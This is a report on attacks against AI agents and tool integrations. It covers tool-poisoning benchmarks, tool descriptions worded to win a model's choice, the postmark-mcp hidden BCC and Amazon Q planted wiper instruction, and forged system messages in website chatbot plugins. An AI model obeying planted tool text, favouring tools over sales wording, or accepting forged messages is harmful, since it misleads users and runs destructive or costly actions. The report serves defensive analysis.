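Twenty-six scenarios used the tool description. Most of the other classes have about 210 valid runs, which corresponds to a single scenario tried across the set-ups and models. The highest success rate, 51.9%, therefore describes one attack, and a differently worded one might do much better or worse. The zero for invisible characters also comes from one scenario. They did not work on the models in this test, but they can still deceive a person looking at an approval screen.

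Among the attacks on descriptions, those with instructions in Chinese or German had an especially high success rate, 66.0%. The paper concludes that safety training is weaker in languages other than English. But these scenarios also presented the request as a compliance requirement, so language may not fully explain the result. A reviewer who reads only the English in tool definitions would miss an effective attack.

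The names of four scenarios refer to streamed results, notifications, tools added during a session and shadowing, but the scenarios tested only whether a description that made claims about these mechanisms would mislead the model. The 3.8% for tools added during a session, for instance, is not an estimate of how often a change after approval would succeed.

### Why earlier tests found higher rates

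The best-known earlier study, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), found a much higher maximum success rate. It tested 20 model settings on 1,348 cases, written with the help of language models around 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. No model explicitly refused in more than 3% of cases.

Wang and colleagues studied attacks in which the poisoned tool influences the agent without running. They put a poisoned tool definition next to a server's real tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool call the model wrote. The attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool in the way the planted text specified. A call to the poisoned tool counted as a failure because it would be less stealthy.

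Shaikh and Montaruli, by contrast, counted calls to the malicious server's tools as successes. About half of their vulnerable cells come from such calls, and most of these would probably be failures under MCPTox's rules. They also required the agent to send the call, whereas Wang and colleagues needed only the model's output. The two tests also used different attacks and mostly different models, so the fall in the highest success rate from 72.8% to 49.7% does not show that models have become safer.

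The attack success rate against DeepSeek-R1 was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the Dynatrace test. A model of the same name can therefore look like one of the worst choices or one of the best, depending on the attacks, how the model connects to the tools and how the results are scored.

The test results are somewhat more consistent on which attacks work. In MCPTox, attacks that changed the inputs of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average. Attacks meant to make the agent call an unrelated tool succeeded less often, in 36.7% of cases when the user asked for the poisoned tool's function and 26.7% when the user asked for something else. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed input is harder to detect because the call still matches the user's request. The Dynatrace test also found a high success rate for manipulated inputs, but in only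 one scenario.

They also found that a malicious instruction has to suit the place where it appears. They took commands that an older test had put in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. Against the small model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, these commands succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. The older commands had no condition linking them to the user's task, so the model mostly ignored them. A business that tests its assistant with a standard set of injected commands could get a reassuring result only because the commands don't suit the place where they were inserted.

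Shaikh and Montaruli describe their work as the first comparison across frameworks with real tool execution. At least two earlier benchmarks checked the effects of attacks, contrary to their claim that such benchmarks measured only whether a model complied. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran real tools and checked whether files or other parts of the workspace had changed. The average attack success rate was 40.35% across 2,000 attack cases and ten models. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) counted an attack as successful only when the test environment contained evidence of it, such as a new file or outgoing data.

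The MSB average covers 12 kinds of attack, including malicious tool results and combinations of several techniques, so it is not comparable with the 22.9% either. GPT-5's results in that test ranged from 0% to 98.75% depending on the attack, so a model's average depends as much on the mix of attacks as on the model.

Both 2025 papers report that more capable models were often easier to attack because they are better at following instructions and using tools. In MCPTox, turning on reasoning mode raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. The July 2026 results do not support this as a general rule. Mistral Large 3 did worse than the much smaller Ministral 3 14B, but Anthropic's newest models did far better than its older ones.

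### From frameworks to business assistants

The Dynatrace test did not include hosted business products, such as a ready-made assistant that a company subscribes to. The makers of these products can add approval screens, filters and limits on which tools an employee may connect. The seven finished clients that Huang and colleagues tested differed widely in which attacks they blocked, so the similarity between frameworks is weak evidence of how finished products behave.

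A business deploying a model can intervene too. Shaikh and Montaruli gave every model the same system prompt, so their results do not show what a business could gain by changing it. Han tested one possible addition on three models in three agent programs, a label telling the model to inspect a tool's code before calling it and not to call the tool if it could not read the code. With the label, the model failed to refuse the attack in 9.4% of runs, down from 90.6%.

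A false record in the agent's memory saying the user had already approved the tool pushed the share back up to 61.7%. Adding a note that the stored records were unverified lowered it to 4.4%. Which text had more influence depended on the model. Such a label may help, but Han treats it as an addition to permissions and isolation because an attacker who can write to the same context window can weaken it.

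None of these rates measures how likely a business is to encounter a poisoned tool. OX Security, which sells security products, examined open-source components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, it found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. That figure covers only flagged servers and is unrelated to the 22.9%.

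### Five reports to vendors, all rejected

Before publication, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. Only the report to deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, was filed as tool poisoning. The others concerned related weaknesses, such as changes to a tool's definition after approval and missing checks on a tool's inputs. The makers of most of the other frameworks in the test received no report.

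The maintainers of the MCP software kit responded to a report about tool definitions that change after approval. They said the protection is for the host to review tool calls, not to rely on a notification that the attacker controls. This is a fair point, because a malicious server could withhold the notification. But if the host shows only the call, the user may not see the changed definition that caused it.

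LangChain received two reports. It replied to one that its library should pass on exactly what the MCP server supplies, and added, "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The other report was about a function that skipped checks on the format of tool inputs, and LangChain said the function worked as intended.

Microsoft's reply concerned AutoGen, a separate project from the AG2 framework in the test. The company argued that an attacker would already need to control an MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation treats such servers as trusted. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.tools.mcp._workbench* does warn programmers to connect only to trusted servers. Deepset similarly expected users to vet an outside server as they would any other outside service, but promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

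These positions follow a normal rule in software security that a program need not defend itself against a component its owner has chosen to trust. Model Context Protocol's security policy also lists intentional behaviours that it does not count as vulnerabilities. In April 2026, LangChain and Anthropic gave OX Security a similar answer about a different problem, in which a server's settings could run commands on the host machine. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that both companies called this expected behaviour, and that Anthropic pointed out that the user had to approve the settings change.

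Shaikh and Montaruli object that this leaves nobody responsible for the text a trusted server supplies. Each organisation relies on another layer to check it, and they note that no model provider guarantees by contract that its model will resist prompt injection. They think frameworks could at least record each definition and flag later changes. They also recommend scanning the text, although their own simple scanner caught fewer than half of the scenarios.

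The vendors' argument is strongest when the business can read and judge a server before connecting it. It is weaker when a programmer installs a package from a public list and the framework never displays the tool descriptions. The business has then formally chosen to trust the server, but perhaps nobody there has read the text that the model will follow.

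## Tool descriptions written to be chosen over competitors

Preference manipulation means wording a tool's name or description so that a model picks that tool over others that would do the job as well or better. A supplier can profit from this without stealing anything. If an assistant has two tools for booking hotels, for example, each supplier wants the model to call its own, and each writes its own tool's description, which the model reads before choosing. The manipulation needs no permissions beyond those the business has already granted. The employee may still get a good room, but the business may pay more than it had to and never learn that the other supplier was cheaper.

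### How a model picks one of several similar tools

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes tool selection in three steps. The host application searches its catalogue for tools whose text resembles the request, then puts their definitions into the context window, and the model picks one. A host with only a few tools can skip the search and load them all.

The model has no experience of the tools, so it has their prices and failure rates only if the host supplies them or the supplier includes them in the description. When two tools are both described as finding and reserving hotel rooms, the model has little basis for choosing between them, so an adjective or a tool's place in the list can determine which one it selects.

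The host calls only the chosen tool, so only that tool's result enters the context window. The employee sees one hotel at one price, whereas a web search would have shown several offers side by side. A log of tool calls would record which supplier the model used, but not what the other would have charged, because the host never called that supplier's tool.

Models prefer some tools over others even when nobody is trying to exploit those preferences. Blankenstein and colleagues gave seven models ten groups of five interchangeable tools from an ordinary marketplace, with 100 requests per group, and rotated the order of the list. A model with no preference would have chosen each tool 20% of the time. For each model, the researchers calculated the share of choices that would have to change for every tool to be chosen equally often, then did the same for every position in the list. The average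 of these two shares ranged from 25% for Qwen3 235B to 38% for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

### One edited description over 1,000 requests

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a supplier could influence a model's choice between tools by editing one tool's description. They took 258 requests from a public test of tool calling, each with the one tool needed to answer it, and added to each a second tool with the same inputs and nearly the same name. They ran every request with the tools in both orders, because models often favour the first tool listed.

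When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the one listed second in 13.6%. Averaged over both orders, each tool would get 46.9%. The researchers then added a sentence to one description, saying that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. The edited tool's share rose to 78.3% and the other's fell to 10.5%.

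Suppose these were two booking services and a company's staff made 1,000 requests. The counts below are based on the study's percentages, including the share of cases in which the model used at least one tool correctly.

| Tool that the model used correctly | Identical descriptions | One description edited |
|---|---|---|
| Only the edited tool (service A) | 341 | 684 |
| Only the unedited tool (service B) | 341 | 6 |
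| Both tools | 128 | 99 |
| Neither tool | 190 | 211 |

One sentence would leave service B with 6 requests of its own instead of 341. Since the services are identical, the staff would hardly notice a difference in the results. But if A charged more, the company would pay the higher price on several hundred extra bookings.

The test used general tool calls, and results for real bookings could differ. A model that called both tools would have made two reservations, which a host or a more careful model might prevent. The averages also don't show the effect of order. With identical descriptions in a fixed order, the first service would get 802 correct uses and the second 136, a gap about as large as the one the sentence produced.

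### Praise and copied names as a way into an attack

*MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2025) treats advertising in MCP tool descriptions as an attack for commercial gain. In its scenario, an attacker publishes a paid MCP server and earns a fee each time a model chooses it. The crude version of the attack puts a superlative at the start of the tool's name or description. In tests with eight kinds of server, five models and ten requests per server, this version had a 100% success rate in most settings.

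A customer or marketplace reviewer might notice such blatant praise, so the researchers also made a subtler version. They had GPT-4o rewrite descriptions in four advertising styles: authoritative, emotional, exaggerated and subliminal. The program then repeatedly altered and combined the drafts, keeping those that GPT-4o judged least suspicious. The researchers report that the resulting descriptions were still highly effective and harder to detect.

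Zhang and colleagues included the crude version of preference manipulation in MSB, their October 2025 benchmark, along with name collision, in which a tool's name closely resembles a competitor's. They made malicious copies of ordinary tools and left the originals available. For name collision they added a version suffix to the copy's name, and for preference manipulation they put a sentence of praise at the start of the copy's description.

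Choosing the copy does no measurable damage by itself, so the researchers combined each technique with a second attack. The copy returned a false error message containing instructions, returned a message made to look as if it came from the user, or had an unnecessary input field for the model's name. A run counted as a success only if the second attack worked too.

| Model | Similar name, false error | Praise, false error | Praise, posing as user | Praise, extra field |
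|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0% | 11.3% | 23.8% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.5% | 8.8% | 28.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.3% | 18.8% | 54.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.3% | 41.3% | 36.3% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 20.0% | 6.3% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.8% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.0% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
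| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 86.3% |
| Average | 14.6% | 30.4% | 32.4% | 42.5% |

These figures show how often each attack succeeded, not how often models picked the copy. GPT-5 hardly ever obeyed a false error or a message posing as the user, even when no honest tool was available, so its near-zero scores on those attacks are weak evidence of which tool it preferred. The attack in the last column, which only needed the model to fill in a field, succeeded against GPT-5 86.3% of the time. GPT-4o-mini filled in the extra field in 95.0% of runs when it had no alternative, but in only 5.0% when the honest tool was also available. The extra field may have made it less likely to choose the copy, though the benchmark does not test this.

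The name-collision runs give a rough comparison without praise, because the copy kept the original's description and only added a version suffix to its name. With a false error as the second attack, these runs succeeded 14.6% of the time on average, compared with 30.4% for the runs with praise. False errors succeeded 39.2% of the time when the malicious tool had no competitor, so the rate would have been about 20% if models had chosen between the copy and the original at random. The name-collision rate was lower than that, so the suffix may have put models off, and the gap could overstate the effect of praise. On this evidence, praise attracts calls, but a version suffix may not.

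### Praise against facts in 2026

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ran a more careful test on two newer but small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. He fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data and used praise that made no checkable claim. In each trial the model had to call one of two tools. Adding four kinds of praise at once raised a tool's share of calls by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A single superlative raised it about as much as a verifiable specification did, such as the resolution of a weather forecast.

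The praise also led to worse choices. When one tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, adding praise to its description made nano choose it more often, up from 16% to 51% of trials, and mini up from 0% to 21%. One task was to book a calendar event for 40 people, with one tool limited to 5 attendees and the other to 100. Nano picked the inadequate tool in 5% of trials without praise and 35% with it, while mini never picked it. Neither model picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise its description contained.

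Wang calls the results provisional because independent ratings of the phrases are incomplete. In an earlier, exploratory part of his study, he tested sales copy on five models. All of them chose it in most trials, from 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95% for DeepSeek-V3. But that copy was also longer and hinted at extra abilities, and he had picked subjects where earlier runs showed large effects, so these figures are better evidence that sales copy increases selection than of how much it does. Neither part of the study included OpenAI's largest models or Anthropic's newest.

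*BiasBusters* seems to conflict with these results. Blankenstein and colleagues found that promotional wording had little consistent influence, and that how closely a tool's description matched the request best predicted its share of selections. But they compared 50 existing tools that differed in many respects, while Faghih's group and Wang changed one element in a pair of otherwise matching tools. The findings are compatible if praise matters most when the model has little else to choose by. Businesses are likely to face that situation with close substitutes, such as two travel agencies or two suppliers of office goods.

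### Where description ends and manipulation begins

Researchers disagree about how to view this behaviour. The MPMA paper classes it as a form of prompt injection and calls the supplier malicious. Faghih and colleagues see it as both an opportunity for developers to promote their tools and a weakness that others could exploit. Blankenstein and colleagues largely blame the model, which treats equivalent suppliers unequally even when the differences in their wording are innocent.

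One option is to let a definition describe a tool but not tell the model to use it. This fits the rule that a definition should direct the model only within the tool's own function, because a request to be called whenever possible is an attempt to influence which supplier the model chooses. The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that enforcing this restriction alone would achieve little.

| What the supplier added to the description | Edited tool | Unedited tool |
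|---|---|---|
| A request to call the tool whenever possible | 71.5% | 23.6% |
| A claim to be the most effective tool | 79.5% | 18.0% |
| Both of these in one sentence | 78.3% | 10.5% |
| A statement that the tool is actively maintained | 79.7% | 18.6% |
| An example of how to use it | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Several edits together | 75.6% | 6.2% |

The claim to be the most effective moved more calls than the request did. A ban on instructions would leave that claim alone.

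Whether a description is true is a better test, but it does not settle every case either. A false user count is deceptive, and a reviewer can check it. The statement about maintenance may be accurate, yet it worked about as well as the superlative. Usage examples are good documentation, and Faghih and colleagues note that MCP's guidance recommends them. A supplier that adds an example gains a few calls by making the tool easier to use correctly, which is hard to call manipulation.

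Praise in a tool description is hard to defend on the grounds that suppliers have always boasted and buyers know how to discount it, because the buyer never sees it. The model reads the description and acts on the employee's behalf, and in Wang's tests the model gave a checkable fact no more weight than a superlative. The defence is weaker still when a supplier rewrites its text until reviewers stop noticing the sales pitch, as in the second version of MPMA, since that supplier can hardly claim to be informing anyone.

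The most defensible rule for tool descriptions therefore seems to be a ban on false claims, instructions about which supplier to choose, and wording meant to escape review. Whether to allow general praise is still disputed, but a business can remove it from the descriptions its own assistant reads without settling that question.

### What a business could check

These are all laboratory results, and none is a confirmed case of a supplier winning orders this way from a business's assistant. The MPMA paper estimates that such attacks could shift more than $200,000 a year among web search servers alone, but this figure is calculated from assumptions. A real case would be difficult to prove because, even if anyone could read the boast in the description, proving that it changed the assistant's choice would require the customer's logs and a test with different wording.

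Since both booking services legitimately need the same access, a reviewer would have to read their descriptions side by side, then run typical requests with the tools listed in either order, with and without the promotional sentences. The business could also compare each supplier's share of calls with its prices and failures. A directory's rules on promotional text may remove the worst examples before the review.

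Warning the model about promoted tools is less reliable. In Wang's exploratory tests, a system prompt note that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the promoted tool 12 percentage points less often. A "Sponsored" label on the tool reduced how often four of the five models chose it by 26 to 34 points. When tools' limits were numeric, listing them in separate fields and removing the sales text increased how often nano chose the adequate tool from 49% to 88%.

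Blankenstein and colleagues suggest having a smaller model list the tools that can do the job, then choosing one of them at random. In their test, 99.6% of the tools the model listed were suitable, but it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice is fair to suppliers but ignores price, so it doesn't suit a company that has negotiated a discount with one supplier. That company could connect only its preferred service, or have the host choose the supplier by a fixed rule, so that the wording of the descriptions no longer affects which supplier is chosen.

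## Two updates that changed behaviour after approval: postmark-mcp and Amazon Q

When a business reads a supplier's tool descriptions and tests the tools, it checks only one version, and the supplier can publish another the next day. Security writers call a malicious change to an already approved integration a "rug pull". In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its coding assistant, Amazon Q, in which an intruder had planted an instruction to delete files. In September postmark-mcp, a mail server for AI assistants, began sending its developer a hidden copy of every message.

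### postmark-mcp: fifteen clean versions in two days

Businesses use Postmark to email password resets, receipts and newsletters. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server for it on GitHub, with tools for sending mail, listing templates and reading delivery statistics. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), another developer copied the code and uploaded it under the same name, postmark-mcp, to npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Anyone with an npm account can publish there with one command. Postmark said in a statement that it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own server on npm.

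The copy worked as promised for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that BCC'd every outgoing message to the developer. Koi, which sells software for screening packages, found the line after its scanner flagged the new version. The developer did not reply to Koi's request for an explanation and deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed would have kept sending mail to the developer until somebody removed them.

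The developer of postmark-mcp released all the clean versions within about two days, and the malicious ones were public for about eight days before Koi published its report. The Hacker News dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Pages from a package tracker run by the security vendor ReversingLabs agree. *postmark-mcp v1.0.9* dates that version to about 15 September, and *postmark-mcp v1.0.18* dates a later, malicious version to about 17 September. Koi's report followed on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. These dates do not fit Koi's warning about tools that are legitimate "for months" before they become malicious, and about assistants that copy mail to an outsider for months.

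This makes postmark-mcp a weaker example of betrayed trust than most accounts suggest. Few businesses can have come to depend on the package in two days, although Postmark wrote that the developer had built trust over 15 versions. Publishers choose their own version numbers and can release a dozen versions in an afternoon, so a high number is weak evidence of a product's record. Anyone who first installed the newest version after 17 September had the malicious code from the start. Only people who installed the package in the first two days and then updated it saw a harmless tool turn harmful, and nobody has published how many did.

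### Whether someone took over the account

NopalCyber's *Malicious postmark-mcp npm Package Allows Email Exfiltration via MCP Ecosystem* (2025) states that the publisher's account "was compromised", which would make its owner another victim. But it also says that one attacker-controlled account published all the releases, and it gives no evidence of a takeover.

The ESLint incident of July 2018, by contrast, was a confirmed takeover. An attacker got into the npm account of a maintainer of ESLint, a tool for checking JavaScript code, and published a version of one of its packages that tried to steal data during installation. According to ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018), the attacker presumably found the maintainer's reused password in an earlier leak. The project disowned the release and explained what had happened.

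Nobody denied publishing version 1.0.16. The copied mail went to a domain that Koi linked to another of the developer's side projects, and the package disappeared after Koi contacted the developer. Postmark described impersonation from the beginning. The evidence therefore suggests that the same publisher controlled the package throughout, although an outsider cannot rule out a takeover without the account's login records.

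### Downloads, estimates and confirmed harm

Koi estimated that the malicious version had reached about 300 organisations and was copying 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day, but presented these figures as a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, counted each of those as an organisation, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

The Hacker News reported 1,643 total downloads. The two counts are compatible because the package existed for only about ten days, but they rule out the steady weekly use that Koi's wording implies. Infosecurity Magazine said the estimate was based on 15,000 users, which must be an error, since a fifth of that would be 3,000. Even the smaller number probably overstates the package's reach, because it counts downloads rather than users.

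Other signs suggest the attack had a small reach. ReversingLabs listed no public packages that depended on postmark-mcp. Dave Ferguson, a director at ReversingLabs, said the attack may have been only a test, since the genuine project had two stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like. None of these reports names an organisation whose mail the developer received, and Koi's phrase "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails" is based on its own estimate. Still, each message sent through the malicious version would have gone to the developer. Postmark advised users to remove the package, search their mail logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

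### Amazon Q: a planted instruction in an official release

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. One version is an extension for Visual Studio Code. AWS publishes the extension, but the source code is public, so anyone can propose a change by submitting a pull request. The intruder used a pull request to gain permission to change the code directly. The account below draws on two AWS bulletins from 2025, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* and another on AWS's build service, and on the public records collected in Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. Zenity sells security products for AI agents.

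1. The intruder submitted a pull request, and AWS's automated build service ran the code in it. That code extracted an access token from the build machine's memory.
2. The token carried permission to change the extension's repository, which it should not have had. On Sunday 13 July 2025 the intruder added a file containing a destructive instruction, away from the main branch of the code.
3. Twenty minutes later the intruder changed the packaging script on the main branch so that it would fetch this file. The script did so only when building a public release, so tests ran without it. The note attached to the change repeated the wording of a genuine one.
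4. On 17 July AWS released version 1.84.0 with the planted code inside.

The code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line tool whenever the extension started, instruct it to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and let it use every tool without the user's approval. The model would have had the same access as the programmer, including access to the company's AWS account.

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported the weakness in the build service, and AWS discovered while investigating that somebody had already exploited it. According to Zenity Labs' timeline, AWS removed the downloader late on 18 July (UTC) and released version 1.85.0 early the next day. Version 1.84.0 had been the newest for about 31 and a half hours.

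AWS did not officially inform customers for nearly five more days. It published its bulletin on the evening of 23 July, Pacific time, after 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* had made the incident public. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* criticised the delay because earlier notice would have let customers check their computers at once. The first wording, quoted in SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), said that someone had "attempted" a potentially unapproved change. The updated bulletin acknowledges that the malicious code was distributed with the extension.

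### Two disputes about the Amazon incident

The first dispute is over how the change got in. Corey Quinn, a writer on AWS, said that the intruder had submitted a pull request and AWS had merged it, which would mean that AWS accepted the harmful change. AWS says the intruder used a stolen token and didn't need anyone to accept the change. The intruder's own boast fits AWS's version better, since they told 404 Media that a pull request from an account with no access had brought them "admin credentials on a silver platter". However, Zenity Labs found no public record of activity in June by the account that made the July changes. In The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, asked AWS to publish the pull request.

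Quinn also disputed AWS's assurance that no customer had lost anything, because the planted instruction would have logged deletions on the user's own computer and AWS had no way to inspect all those computers. This objection would be serious if AWS had relied only on an absence of complaints, but AWS said that a syntax error had stopped the code from working, which applies to every copy. Tenable's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217*, specifies that the planted code did run when the extension started, but the error prevented it from successfully calling the Amazon Q tool. That would explain why The Stack could report signs of the code running on customers' machines even though nobody had confirmed a deletion.

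The intruder claimed to have broken the code on purpose, as a warning. Either way, the release had already passed through AWS's process, and the people who installed it were protected because the planted code was faulty. AWS has not said how many people installed it. SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 installations covers the extension's whole history, not just version 1.84.0.

### A new instruction and a new line of code

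Amazon Q's update would have changed the model's instructions, while the postmark-mcp update changed what a tool did with a correct request, as in the example of the bookkeeper's invoice and the hidden copy. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* described the added line as an instruction to agents to copy the mail, but the model received no such instruction. The server's code added the address after the model had sent its request.

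The difference affects which defences could work. A model might have refused Amazon Q's planted instruction, because deleting everything a user owns is an alarming request. Training a model to distrust text in tool results would have helped less, since the planted code presented the instruction to the assistant as the user's own request. Refusal could not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the model received no harmful instruction.

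The table compares what a reviewer could have found in each place.

| Place to look | postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Amazon Q 1.84.0 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | No sign of the change | No sign, because the instruction was inside the extension's code |
| Confirmation dialog | A correct call to the mail tool | No dialog, because the planted command turned confirmation off |
| Official source code | No sign, because only the npm copy had the extra line | The altered packaging script on the main branch, with the instruction stored elsewhere |
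| Released package | One added line | The planted code, including the instruction |
| Records of actions | An extra recipient in the mail logs | A list of deletions on the user's computer, if the command had worked |

Reading the prompts or definitions would not have revealed the hidden copies. A reviewer who compared the code of version 1.0.16 with the previous version would have found a single changed line, which added a BCC to a fixed outside address. That is hard to justify in a general mail tool. A tester could also have found the copies without reading any code, by sending a message through the new version and checking the mail service's log for recipients nobody had asked for.

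A search of Amazon Q's released package for text addressed to a model could have found the instruction. Checking the source code alone was less reliable, because the packaging script built the final product from a file that was not in the main branch. A business that wants to know what it is running has to inspect the package it will install.

Neither update needed a new permission. postmark-mcp already had permission to send email, and Amazon Q already ran on the programmer's computer with the programmer's access. Both updates would have passed a rule that requires a new review only when an integration requests more access, and an administrator setting that holds back newly added actions.

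### How one approval comes to cover every later version

Approval usually applies to a product rather than a specific version. An administrator might test version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp, find it sound and add postmark-mcp to the list of permitted tools. If the installation updates itself, version 1.0.16 then replaces the tested version under the same name, with the same credentials and still on the permitted list. The administrator has in effect approved every future release after examining only one.

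The approval also covers anyone who can publish a release under the publisher's name, whether by stealing a password, as at ESLint, or a build token, as at AWS. Semgrep points out that using the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided postmark-mcp. That is good advice against impostors, which keep appearing. In June 2026 a malware database listed a package that posed as an official database server for MCP (OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026)). But choosing the official product would not have protected users of Amazon Q 1.84.0, which was itself official, or users of the MCP server from Postman, a developer software company unconnected to Postmark. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three versions of Postman's own package from November 2025 as malicious.

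After its incident, ESLint advised using a lockfile, which records the exact version of each package so that new releases are not installed automatically. It also warned maintainers about services that automatically accept updates to other people's packages. An approved integration can likewise be pinned to a specific version. Pinning is as necessary for skill files as for code, since a new version can contain different instructions.

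A lockfile gives little protection against changes to a remote MCP server. The operator can change the code on its own machines while the name, address and tool definitions stay the same, and the business installs nothing, so it has no update to hold back. The business must rely on the operator's conduct, its contract with the operator and whatever logs it can get from other systems.

### The case against waiting

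But delaying updates leaves known flaws open, as the Amazon Q extension also shows. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in a component of the Amazon Q plugins that could let commands hidden in a project's configuration files run when a programmer opened the project and agreed to trust it. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories* reports that attackers could have used it to steal cloud credentials. AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April 2026 and released a fix on 12 May, according to SC Media, but did not publish its bulletin until 23 June.

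A business that updated automatically could have had the fix six weeks before that bulletin. One that updated only in response to public warnings would have gone without it for those six weeks, while anyone could have compared the old and new versions to work out what AWS had fixed. The July 2025 incident is also a reason to update. Version 1.85.0 was the fix for version 1.84.0, so a company that had frozen the extension at 1.84.0 would have kept the malicious code.

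A short wait before installing updates is a compromise, and much depends on its length. A two-day wait would have avoided Amazon Q 1.84.0, provided the update system then skipped the bad version and installed the corrected one. A seven-day wait after the release of postmark-mcp 1.0.16 would have ended on 24 September, a day before Koi's report. For the 2026 flaw, a seven-day wait would have delayed the fix only until 19 May.

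Waiting to install an update also depends on somebody else finding the problem first. Automated scanners can examine a package as soon as it appears, before other customers are harmed, but they may miss a single ordinary-looking line. Koi says its scanner caught the change as soon as version 1.0.16 introduced it, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the public warning still took eight days.

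How long a business should wait before installing an update therefore depends on the product. A long wait is riskier for a large extension that opens untrusted files and has a history of security fixes than for a small mail connector whose current version works. A business can hold each connector update until someone has compared it with the current version and sent a test message. Few customers could read every change to the extension, so most can probably manage only a delay of a few days, with a way to install urgent fixes at once.

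## Website chatbots whose plugin assembles the prompt

A shop owner can add a chatbot to the shop's website by installing a plugin instead of hiring a programmer. The owner chooses a name and a greeting, edits ready-made instructions and tells the plugin which pages to read. The plugin assembles the system prompt, collects the site's text and relays each message to a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The plugin is therefore the host application, and it controls the whole context window, including parts the owner may never see.

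Researchers presented the first large study of prompt injection in these plugins at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They examined 17 plugins that ran on more than 10,000 public websites and found that careless design let outsiders put their own text in the parts of the prompt the model is most likely to follow. They did not accuse any plugin maker of planting instructions, as the intruder did in Amazon Q.

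### How much of the prompt the owner writes

Some of the plugins work only with WordPress, a common program for building websites. They usually need the owner's API key, a code that the model provider uses to bill the owner's account. Others are hosted services that work on any website, and their makers manage the account with the provider. An owner who supplies the key can look up the plugin's requests in the provider's logs, but a customer of a hosted service usually can't.

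The researchers extracted system prompts from 219 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin in the study. About 76% were close variations on known templates, and 31% were exact copies. Owners mostly added a chatbot name, business details or a preferred tone. About 5% of the prompts instructed the chatbot to collect personal information such as contact details, which then reached both the plugin's maker and the model provider.

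Even if an owner replaced the template, the plugin still added text to the prompt. The most popular plugin added a block of instructions to the system prompt for each tool the owner switched on. At least three others added text from the website to the system prompt when a visitor asked a question, so the prompt could change from one question to the next.

The researchers found the websites by searching an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sites included those of local governments, universities and international airports, although only 7.5% ranked among the million most popular. The April 2025 snapshot contained 17,474 chatbot sites. The researchers also installed each plugin on their own WordPress site, connected it to an OpenAI model and inspected the network traffic.

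### False messages in the conversation history

A model provider's basic interface handles each request separately, so a chatbot must resend the earlier messages with each new question. In 8 of the 17 plugins, the visitor's browser kept this history and sent it back to the plugin each time. Each message had a label for its supposed source, such as the visitor, the assistant or the system. These plugins passed the history to the model without checking that it was genuine.

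Visitors can change what their browsers send, so they could rewrite the assistant's earlier replies or invent new ones. With seven of the eight plugins, they could also add a message labelled as system.

A forged system message defeats the order of authority among instructions because the model relies on labels, and the label presents the visitor's text as if the deploying business had written it. A model that ranks instructions correctly would give the forged message the same authority as the real system prompt, and might let it replace the real one because it comes later. The researchers add that these messages differ from the examples used to train models to resist overrides.

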